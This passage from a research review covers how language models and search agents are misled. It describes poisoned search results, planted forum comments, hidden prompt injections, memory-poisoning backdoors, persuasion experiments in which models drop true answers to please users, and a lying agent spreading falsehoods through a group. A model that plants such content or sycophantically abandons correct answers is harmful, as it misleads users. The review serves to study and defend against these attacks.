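The scoring also slightly overstated the attack's success rate, because it counted any reply that contained the false answer. One such reply, from GPT-4, said that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and that Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in this one. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the rate for GPT-4 on the first set of questions fell from 97% to 92%.

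An agent that could search several times before answering was harder to fool. The attack succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three sets.

### Live search engines in 2024

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked two commercial products, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets on their own website, then asked both products for recommendations from that site. Naming the site ensured the search would find the pages, so these tests measured only the second condition.

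Bing normally recommended both of two similar invented cameras. When the page for one contained an attack, Bing often left the other out, so it recommended the camera with the attack 2.5 times as often. Against real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the attack raised an invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, about the same as the 57.9% rate for the real ones.

Most of these attacks hid instructions to the model, so the figures mainly measure prompt injection and are weak evidence about belief. Some tests used no instructions. When a model had to choose between plugins (add-on tools from outside companies), wildly exaggerated claims could get a plugin chosen, but ordinary praise could not.

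Nestaas and colleagues also tested four competing pages with several attacking at once. Each page did better by attacking than by abstaining, whatever the others did, but when all four attacked, the engines recommended each one less often than when none did. Success rates from tests with a single attacker may therefore be higher than attackers would achieve in a market where many sellers try the same thing.

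### Newer models and false evidence

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of the top ten real Google results with planted ones. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

| What the researchers planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
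|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a page | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Hidden false facts in a page | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0% |
| False snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0% |
| One page that appears to come from an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Three different kinds of source that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% | 0% |
| An institutional page and two pages citing it | 37.2% | 65.9% | 0% |

Hidden instructions were the most effective attack on search engines in 2024, but these models almost never followed them. Although the comparison is rough, because the two studies used different questions and different hidden text, it suggests that models have become better at ignoring planted instructions than at doubting planted evidence.

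The overall success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 13.4%. This is far below the roughly 90% in *PoisonedRAG*. The models were newer, but they also saw at least seven genuine results beside the planted ones and could run further searches, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to better models.

A model that resists false documents on one task can accept them on another. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the attacker's product in 0.8% of cases. But when Chen and colleagues asked about add-on skills for AI agents and planted several agreeing sources, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted invented skills in 17 of 18 cases. With no attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised against OpenClaw, a genuine agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases, so some of its resistance may be a general suspicion of unfamiliar products.

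Counting only outright recommendations also misses smaller effects. Of the failed attacks that used an institutional page and two pages citing it, 15% still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

### Short comments on popular pages

Chen and colleagues assumed the search would return a planted page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how often this happens. Their attacker adds a comment to a page that search engines already rank highly, such as a Reddit thread.

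Researchers at Cornell Tech gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. Sites where users post content supplied 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions on a topic, so one comment on such a page could affect many reports.

They then simulated an attack without posting anything online. For each topic and agent, they picked the user-content page that the agent had retrieved most often and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to that page's search snippet. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

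| Agent | Saw the planted words | Named the invented product, if it saw them | Named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The 38–51% of reports that the paper's abstract gives as affected comes from the middle column, which counts only runs where the agent saw the words. Across all runs, the attack succeeded 22–37% of the time.

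Snippets are short, so 13 words make up a large part of one. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads from up to three targeted pages per topic, with about 130 planted words at the end of each. The planted text was at most 4% of what they retrieved, but agents that saw it still named the invented product in 30–53% of reports.

A mention is a modest success and does not show that the comment outweighed reliable sources. In one example, a 12-word comment got an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin into a report that also recommended several real ones.

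Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov did not attack ChatGPT or Google's products, because that would have meant posting false comments on the live web. Their study therefore does not support the headline of Antipov's (2026) Russian news report, *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?"). The researchers did count citations in reports from two commercial agents. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI's Deep Research.

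An AI system can also cite a page without relying on it much. The 2026 study *Answer Bubbles* found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, often cite forums such as Reddit and Quora but take much less content from them than from other cited sources. A comment on these forums may therefore influence AI Overviews less than it influenced the open-source agents.

### When a document outweighs what the model knows

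Bayes' rule shows roughly when false documents should change a model's answer. Suppose training has left the model with odds of 30 to 1 in favour of the true answer, and each independent document for the false answer is four times as likely to appear if that answer is correct. One document cuts the odds to 7.5 to 1, two to about 1.9 to 1, and three to about 1 to 2, so the third reverses the answer. If the model has no information about a subject, the odds start even and one document is enough.

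**Prior knowledge and plausibility.** *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models on subjects the models could not already know about. Shah and Ozgur generated 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, and removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. They put one false article at the top of the first set of search results. Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% for GPT-5 and from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3, another OpenAI model.

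But a model following Bayes' rule should still have favored the true answers, because several articles supported each one and usually only one supported the false answer. The models could search without limit, yet GPT-5 averaged 6.6 tool calls with the false article present and 6.5 without it, and the models stayed confident in their wrong answers. In a small test with the same search tool, people's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%.

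Shah and Ozgur suspect that models trust whatever ranks first, but they did not test other positions, and Chen and colleagues found that rank made little difference. Another possible advantage is that the false article was written for the question, while the model had to piece together the true answer from several articles.

Plausibility also seems to matter when a model has some general knowledge of the subject. Agents that saw a planted comment about an invented roadside assistance service named it in 45–100% of reports, but named an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov suggest that the model was more sceptical of an unknown currency, though they had few runs on each topic. According to *The Facade of Truth* (2026), fabricated supporting evidence strengthened models' belief in misinformation and in one case changed GPT-5's advice.

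Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when more distinct sources supported the false claim, but repeating the same source had no effect. So models discount obvious copies, as they should under Bayes' rule. They are much worse at recognising that a news article, a forum post and an official-looking page all come from one author, which may not be detectable from the text alone.

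*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when planted claims look better supported. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions from a collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones about invented brands. The planted claims and the number of pages stayed the same, but the presentation changed from bare assertions to realistic reviews and then to pages with ratings, certificates and reports. The better supported the claims looked, the worse the agents were at recognising the evidence as unreliable. Agents that chose their own searches were less likely to end up recommending the invented brand than models given a fixed set of pages, but they were not consistently better at spotting the bad evidence.

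**Match and wording.** A page that closely matches the user's question can help with both conditions. In tests by Nestaas and colleagues, Bing mentioned only the attacker's camera in 36% of answers when the planted text echoed the request, compared with 0–9% otherwise. *Answer Bubbles* found that two AI search products used more content from sources with words expressing cause or certainty, and less from highly subjective ones. That study observed existing pages, so the wording may not be the cause, as pages that explain things confidently may also be more useful in other ways.

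### Entries that outlast the session

Once an agent has saved a claim from a planted page, the attacker no longer needs the page to stay in the search results. This can happen even within a single task. Co-STORM keeps notes as it works, so a planted comment it cites once stays in those notes and can reach the final report.

Long-term memory extends the effect to later tasks. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack described by Chen and colleagues, applies the idea behind *PoisonedRAG* to agents by planting entries in their long-term memory or in the collections they search. It is a backdoor, since the agent retrieves the planted entries when a request contains a trigger.

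In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues planted invented facts in newer models' memories. The two retrieval conditions also apply here, since in each later conversation the software has to retrieve the planted entry and the model has to act on it.

Even an entry that rarely comes up can eventually have an effect. Suppose the software retrieves it in one conversation in twenty, and the model then acts on it 60% of the time, the lowest rate in that study. The chance is then only 3% in any one conversation, but over n independent conversations the chance that it happens at least once is

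$$1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.60)^n$$

After 50 conversations, this is about 78%. A false entry that the user does not find and delete can therefore do more harm than a web page that the agent reads once and does not store.

### From chosen questions to the open web

The *PoisonedRAG* results apply most directly to an assistant that searches a limited collection, such as a company's documents, and reads only a few texts. An employee who can add files to that collection could plausibly supply most of what the model reads on a narrow question. On the open web, a new page has to compete with other pages on the subject for a place in the results.

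Few experiments make planted text compete with other pages to be retrieved. Nestaas and colleagues named their own site in most of their searches, and Chen and colleagues inserted the planted results themselves. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov used real rankings, but they chose topics on which people often consult forums and targeted the pages their agents had already retrieved most often. On weight-loss supplements, the planted words never reached any of the agents. In a separate test with 460 more varied questions about supplements, the words reached one agent in 21.5% of runs, and it named an invented compound in 10% of runs.

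If planted pages reached 21.5% of searches and then succeeded at the 13.4% average that Chen and colleagues measured, about 3% of answers would recommend the attacker's product. The two figures come from different models and questions, so this only roughly illustrates how much a laboratory success rate can fall when a planted page must first be retrieved. The real figure could be lower, because moderators may delete a comment before a search engine records it. According to Antipov, Reddit told reporters that it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns. But a determined attacker could do better than the simulated one, for instance by getting a comment to the top of a thread instead of the end.

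The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of pages. Many of these tests ask for a recommendation, and adding an unknown brand to a list contradicts nothing the model learned in training. Getting it to say that a well-known event never happened should be harder. Attacks on particular questions may also leave similar questions unaffected. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, and the planted texts changed none of the answers in the test where the attacker could not see the retriever.

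The open web also contains false pages that no attacker planted for AI systems. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that unreliable sites regularly appear in ordinary search results and can change an agent's answer, and *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) studies the same risk in research agents. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a campaign caused a false claim in a chatbot's answer unless they have a baseline from before the campaign began.

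An average over many questions can also hide the cases that matter most to an attacker. In a data void, few pages compete with a planted page for a high rank and few reliable documents contradict it, so both conditions are easier to meet at once.

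## Conversation experiments: arguing a model out of a true answer

In a persuasion attack, a user argues with the model directly instead of planting a page that has to reach it through a search engine. To test these attacks, researchers ask a model questions and keep only the ones it answers correctly. They then argue for a false answer to each, usually over several turns, and ask the question again. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become false.

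### Why a flip rate needs a control

A low flip rate isn't always good. Nobody can mislead a model that never changes its answer, but nobody can correct it either. Researchers therefore also need the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that become right after a challenge. If a model starts with a share a of its answers right, flips at rate f and recovers at rate r, then after a user has disputed every answer the share right is

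$$a(1-f) + (1-a)\,r$$

Suppose three models each get 80 of 100 questions right. The first gives up 40% of its right answers and corrects 15% of its wrong ones, so it loses 32, gains 3 and ends with 51. The second gives up 10% and corrects 60%, and ends with 84. The third never changes an answer, so it has the lowest flip rate but stays at 80, making it less accurate than the second.

An attacker argues only against right answers, so f measures the damage from an attack. But a model that judges arguments well can have the same f as one that ignores them.

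In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small open models gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. The recovery rate is kept down because a model that drops a wrong answer can switch to another wrong one. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) covers eight models and reports that the ratio of flips to recoveries fell as the models got larger, until the two rates were about equal at 7–8 billion parameters. Even equal rates make a model less accurate if it starts with more than half its answers right, because it has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

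In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Tan, Chin and colleagues used the same kinds of appeal to argue for a false answer when a model was right and for the true answer when it was wrong. After three turns on difficult exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave up 51% of its right answers and corrected 85% of its wrong ones, which made it 1.7 times as likely to accept a true correction as a false one. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave up 97% and corrected 99%, so it accepted almost anything. Its overall accuracy would still have risen from 37% to 63%, because it started with more wrong answers than right ones. Even GPT-4o's ratio may overstate how well it distinguishes true corrections from false ones, since a model is probably less sure of the answers it gets wrong and so easier to persuade.

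Models also change some answers when nobody argues with them. To account for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation without the user's challenge and subtracted that version's rate of changed answers from the original rate. In one set of conditions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers without any challenge.

Researchers must also decide how to count answers that a model withdraws without replacing. In *A Capitulation Direction*, the smallest Qwen model flipped less often under emotional pressure than under a simple challenge. Counting withdrawn answers as well made emotional pressure appear more effective, although chance could explain that second difference.

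### The flat-Earth experiment

The best-known study of this kind is *The Earth is Flat because…* by Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023). They collected simple factual questions that GPT-4 could answer and had it write arguments for a false answer to each. For example, the false answer to "Who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale?" was Noah instead of Jonah.

Each conversation began with a plain statement of the falsehood. Up to three more messages then repeated it or added one kind of appeal, either to logic, to the speaker's credentials or to emotion. After every turn, the researchers asked the model the original question and left that question and its answer out of the conversation's history. They stopped as soon as the model gave a false answer.

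| Model | Right at the start | Right answers that became false within four turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.4% | 20.7% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72.2% | 50.1% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 50.9% | 63.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 58.0% | 78.2% |

Across 20 combinations of model and question set, logical appeals worked best in 15 and appeals to credentials in five. The logical appeals often relied on invented evidence, such as fictitious findings about extinct whales in the argument for Noah.

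In between a quarter and a half of conversations, ChatGPT agreed with the user but still gave the true answer to the separate question. Counting only its replies to the user would therefore have overstated how often its answer changed.

The study also gives a rough estimate of how often answers change by chance. GPT-4 had answered every question correctly during selection, yet it got nearly 5% wrong or declined to answer when the researchers asked again before any persuasion. The lowest flip rate for any model after one turn of persuasion, 4.1%, was no higher than that. Because the test stops at the first false answer, a model whose answers vary by chance also has four chances to fail. Chance could therefore account for a meaningful part of GPT-4's 20.7% rate, though it can't explain a rate of 78%.

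### What newer models do

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) repeated the experiment on six models from 2024. On general yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o mini gave up the true answer 16% of the time, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters 55%, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion 96%. True answers to medical questions were harder to defend, and GPT-4o mini's rate rose to 57%. Larger models were not reliably better at resisting. Averaged over all the questions, including some about hate speech, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 resisted more often than the 72-billion version.

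*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) ran the experiment without a disagreeing user. The researchers showed seven models an argument for a wrong option, described only as reasoning that supports another choice, and asked the exam question again. Flip rates ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. GPT-5.1 flipped 23.4% of the time, slightly more than GPT-4 had in 2023, but the questions were harder and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show a lack of progress.

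Flip rates depended far more on the model than on the argument. Ten-sentence arguments worked about as well on average as single-sentence ones. However, picking the most effective argument for each question raised flip rates by up to 23.6 percentage points, so an attacker who can try many arguments does better.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Without offering any evidence, they challenged statements such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "the Earth is round" by appealing to friendship and raising general doubts about what a language model can know. The newer models often rejected the appeals to friendship that had worked on the older ones, but every model eventually gave way. A model counted as giving way even if it only suspended judgement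 in one of five runs, so the results show that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

Huang and Zhang tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, with a single challenge. Most of their questions asked whether an action in a short story was wrong, so they measured how often models changed their answers, not whether the answers were wrong. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without a challenge, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 25.5 points more often. The challenge did not shift Claude Opus 5's verdicts, even on the stories where they were least consistent.

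A model that resists one kind of challenge may give in to another. GPT-5 mini's figure fell to 4.7 points when the user mildly questioned its verdict without stating an opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, with 2.9 points when the user stated an opinion and 15.2 when the user only questioned the verdict. Across ten models, the correlation between the rankings for the two challenges was about zero.

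Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have a known answer. When challenged, one model reworked the problem and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work. Some models have therefore improved since 2023, but the improvement is uneven, and a single flip rate can hide this.

### Drift without an attacker

Models can change their stated views even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views on a subject before and after the models had debated it, read about it or researched it. After ten rounds of debate with another model on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%.

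In another test, models read political works of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions. Grok 4 changed its answer in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%, generally towards the politics of the text. The models changed less when they did their own research, probably because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries. GPT-5 changed its answer in only 1.7% of cases after research, so being asked twice probably explains little of its shift after reading. The debate figures lack a similar comparison, and moral verdicts may vary more when a model is asked twice.

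The researchers then hid the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. With conservative works and a smaller set of questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text and 83–90% after reading the version with those sentences hidden. The general slant of a long text may therefore matter more than its specific arguments on a question, although the automatic search could have missed some relevant sentences.

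The drift suggests that a filter for specific false claims would miss one way of influencing a model. It isn't evidence that reading makes models believe falsehoods, because these questions have no agreed true answers.

### One liar in a group

Companies increasingly have several models work together, which can let a false claim spread from one model to another. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) studied debates in which one model argues persuasively for a wrong answer and can steer the others. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which one such model substantially reduced the group's accuracy and increased agreement on wrong answers.

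In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed one model that promoted a false claim among five honest ones. This setup is a useful test of conformity, the tendency to give whatever answer the group gives, because the honest models would usually outvote the liar if models simply followed the majority. All six exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a simulated web. The liar published articles there, and so did any honest model that came to accept the claim.

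The 540 claims concerned invented things, such as products that don't exist. The table gives the share of honest models that accepted them.

| Model | Asked alone | After ten rounds with one liar |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.0% | 94.5% |

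Conformity can't explain how the claim first spread, because almost none of the honest models accepted it at the start. It may have helped the claim spread further once several of them did. A model could then receive the claim from four neighbours who had all got it from one source, and mistake these copies for independent reports.

The simulated web contained nothing about the invented things except what the models wrote, so the claims filled a data void. These models were accepting unfamiliar claims rather than giving up true answers, and some of that acceptance is reasonable. But Qwen models also accepted 82% of claims the researchers had designed to be impossible, compared with 98% of highly plausible ones.

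Yu and colleagues also removed the liar after five rounds, leaving its articles and the other models' memories in place. In two small models, acceptance five rounds later had changed by less than one percentage point. The experiment ended there, so the false beliefs may have lasted much longer. In one of these models, articles refuting the claims reduced acceptance from 84% to 57%, and a correction sent to every member of the group reduced it to 28%.

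Data from a real network of AI agents is less alarming. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) classified 1% of 673,127 posts on a Reddit-like site for agents as political propaganda. Only 6.6% of the comments under those posts were also political propaganda, and most were neither political nor propaganda. The researchers didn't measure whether any agent's answers changed, so these comments don't show that the agents were unaffected.

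### Persuasive wording and automated fact-checkers

Persuasion can also work without a conversation. An automated fact-checker searches for evidence about a claim and then classifies the claim as true or false. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims using 15 techniques common in propaganda, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording. They tested three small classifiers on two sets of claims based on Wikipedia. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, RoBERTa.

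| Claims | Short claims, no evidence | Short claims, correct evidence supplied | Longer claims, no evidence | Longer claims, correct evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 94.3% | 64.1% | 89.4% |
| Rewritten with a random technique | 68.2% | 76.4% | 57.5% | 72.6% |
| Rewritten with the most damaging technique for each claim | 4.3% | 16.4% | 1.0% | 25.0% |

The bottom row applies only if the attacker can query the fact-checker and pick the version that fools it most. Even a randomly chosen persuasion technique did more damage than typing errors or neutral paraphrases.

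Most of the mistakes would not help someone spread a lie. When the classifier had the correct evidence, a random rewrite got only 7% of short false claims and 4% of longer ones accepted as true, but it caused the classifier to reject 39% of short true claims and 45% of longer ones. An attacker who could choose among all 15 versions got 76% of short false claims and 43% of longer ones accepted. Much of that increase comes from having more attempts, since 15 independent tries with a 7% chance each would succeed at least once 66% of the time.

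Vague wording was the most damaging technique. Changing "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months" makes a claim harder to contradict and removes a detail that a search engine could match. Random rewrites reduced a standard keyword search's recall of the right evidence in its first five results by 16–17 percentage points.

This result partly reflects lost information rather than persuasion. Human checkers found that fewer than 1.5% of a sample of rewritten claims had switched between true and false. But the researchers kept any technique that preserved the original label more than 80% of the time, so other claims may have become too vague to judge. They also didn't test the much larger models that a well-funded fact-checking service could use.

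### Agreement, evidence or pretence

Several explanations are possible when a model abandons a true answer, and they predict different results. Post-training might have taught the model to agree with users, since human raters tend to prefer agreeable replies. The model might treat the user's words as evidence and update on them. Or it might be playing along with what looks like a game.

A tendency to agree with the user doesn't fully explain why models abandon true answers. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, an unattributed argument was enough to change models' answers. RoBERTa, which has no training in pleasing users, also misjudged persuasive claims. But conversation does seem to make models more likely to give in. Nikeghbal and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi in which models often deferred to a counterargument in conversation, even though they could identify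 the right answer when they saw both sides together. The information was similar in both cases, which suggests that the models were deferring to the user.

**Updating on testimony.** A user's disagreement is some evidence of a mistake. Suppose a model is 95% sure of an answer (odds of 19 to 1), and users are five times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one. One dispute should reduce the odds to 3.8 to 1, leaving the model 79% sure. The model should keep its answer, and the same user repeating the objection should not lower its confidence further.

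Some results fit this account. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded challenge had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own verdicts were divided than on questions where they all agreed. Other results don't fit it. In Xu and colleagues' study, repeating a false statement raised flip rates by 40–100% between the first and fourth turns for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, although some of that increase may come from chance flips adding up over more checks. When a question has only two possible verdicts, disputing one is nearly the same as asserting the other. A model that was only weighing evidence should respond similarly to both challenges, but GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each responded very differently to the two.

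Xu and colleagues asked the question separately, which catches a model that agrees only out of politeness. This check may not catch a model that is playing a role, because the persuasive conversation is still in its input. Sokol and colleagues excluded replies that the models described as hypothetical, but acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so. In one of their examples, which reads much like a scene from a play, a DeepSeek model responded to an appeal to personal trust by saying that it had nothing left to hide behind and that the Earth was flat.

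A model's actions are slightly better evidence of what it believes than its words. Geng and colleagues found that models' choices of tools also changed after a debate, in 40.6% of cases for GPT-5, but a model can keep pretending while it uses tools. A stronger test would make models less likely to keep pretending. Slocum and colleagues found that models told to pretend often stopped when asked to examine their own reasoning, or when a false answer would cause real harm. Researchers could run the same tests on persuaded models and compare them with models openly told to pretend.

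Researchers could also check whether a persuaded model still internally represents the answer it abandoned as true. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* reports a pattern of internal activity that helps cause some larger models to give in. This pattern could help explain how a model gives in, but it could appear whether the model had changed its assessment of the facts or only its reply.

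## Audits of public chatbots: how often they repeat state propaganda

In an audit, researchers ask chatbots about false claims that propagandists have already published and count how often the answers repeat them. In the experiments on training, retrieval and conversation, researchers supplied the false claims themselves. Most audits so far concern Russian propaganda, and the best known deal with a group of websites called the Pravda network.

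### The Pravda network

The network has about 150 sites, which automatically copy and translate articles from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. Few people read the sites, but they publish thousands of articles a day. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts the total at 3.6 million in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, estimated a lower rate for that year, about 6,000 a day, but up to 23,000 a day in May 2025, according to Pulse Z, a European news site.

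Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, examined 108 new domains and subdomains of the network. They concluded in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the operators seemed to be publishing so much for so few readers in order to flood language models with pro-Kremlin text, a practice they called LLM grooming. They inferred this purpose largely from the sites themselves, which were automated and nearly identical. DFRLab found some of the text in Common Crawl, so it is certainly available for training.

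Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Seven of the ten also cited the network's articles, according to The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian news site. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow and told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence that at least one propagandist had this aim, but not that it worked.

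### Grooming or data voids

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

The chatbots cited the Pravda network about as often in both audits. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, reports that 56 of the 450 answers in NewsGuard's audit (12%) contained Pravda links. But NewsGuard's rate of repeated falsehoods was more than six times the other audit's, so something other than how often chatbots cited the network must explain most of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues blame NewsGuard's methods. They write that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions or its rules for classifying answers, used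 obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating falsehoods even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard also tested at least six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues did not.

Alyukov and colleagues then tested two explanations for the citations they did find. If Russia had successfully groomed the chatbots, they reasoned, Pravda links should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. If the cause was data voids, the links should appear mainly where reliable sources had published little. They used three kinds of question:

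| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| 3 about well-known claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| 5 very specific ones from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 about details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

They concluded that data voids were the better explanation. Their results are good evidence that the network had not displaced reliable sources on major topics, but they don't rule out more modest grooming. A network that publishes on everything would also be most visible where it has the least competition, so both explanations predict roughly this pattern. Grooming can also succeed by filling a data void.

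Propagandists can also create a void on purpose by inventing an event, which no reliable outlet will have covered, at least until a fact-checker notices. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, argues that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media and optimise their articles for search engines, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but they doubt that Pravda does. They argue that such a campaign would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a fair point about the network's strategy, but it publishes millions of articles a year, so some will fill voids unintentionally.

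### Five audits from 2026

In July 2026 Demos, a British think tank, published an audit of how chatbots handle claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but it was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles. One was that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. According to *AI Manipulation*, a web page by Miller, who co-wrote the report, the researchers asked five models about the claims in English, French and German and collected 3,000 answers.

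In 16.6% of the answers, the model endorsed the claim or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired, developer-only model rather than ChatGPT. Mistral, a French AI company, also distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished assistant. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about the products most people use.

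In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR asked six public chatbots about 15 false claims that NewsGuard had collected from Russia, China and Iran. It asked one neutral question about each claim and one leading question that assumed the claim was true. NPR asked, for example, why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. Overall, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

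NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, accurately analysed its premise or its sources, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

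In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71% of its 128.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) is a much larger audit, covering Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The three researchers work at a centre in Riga that NATO accredits but does not command. They collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews, and counted how many cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences. The rate was 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were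 to openly Russian state media and institutions.

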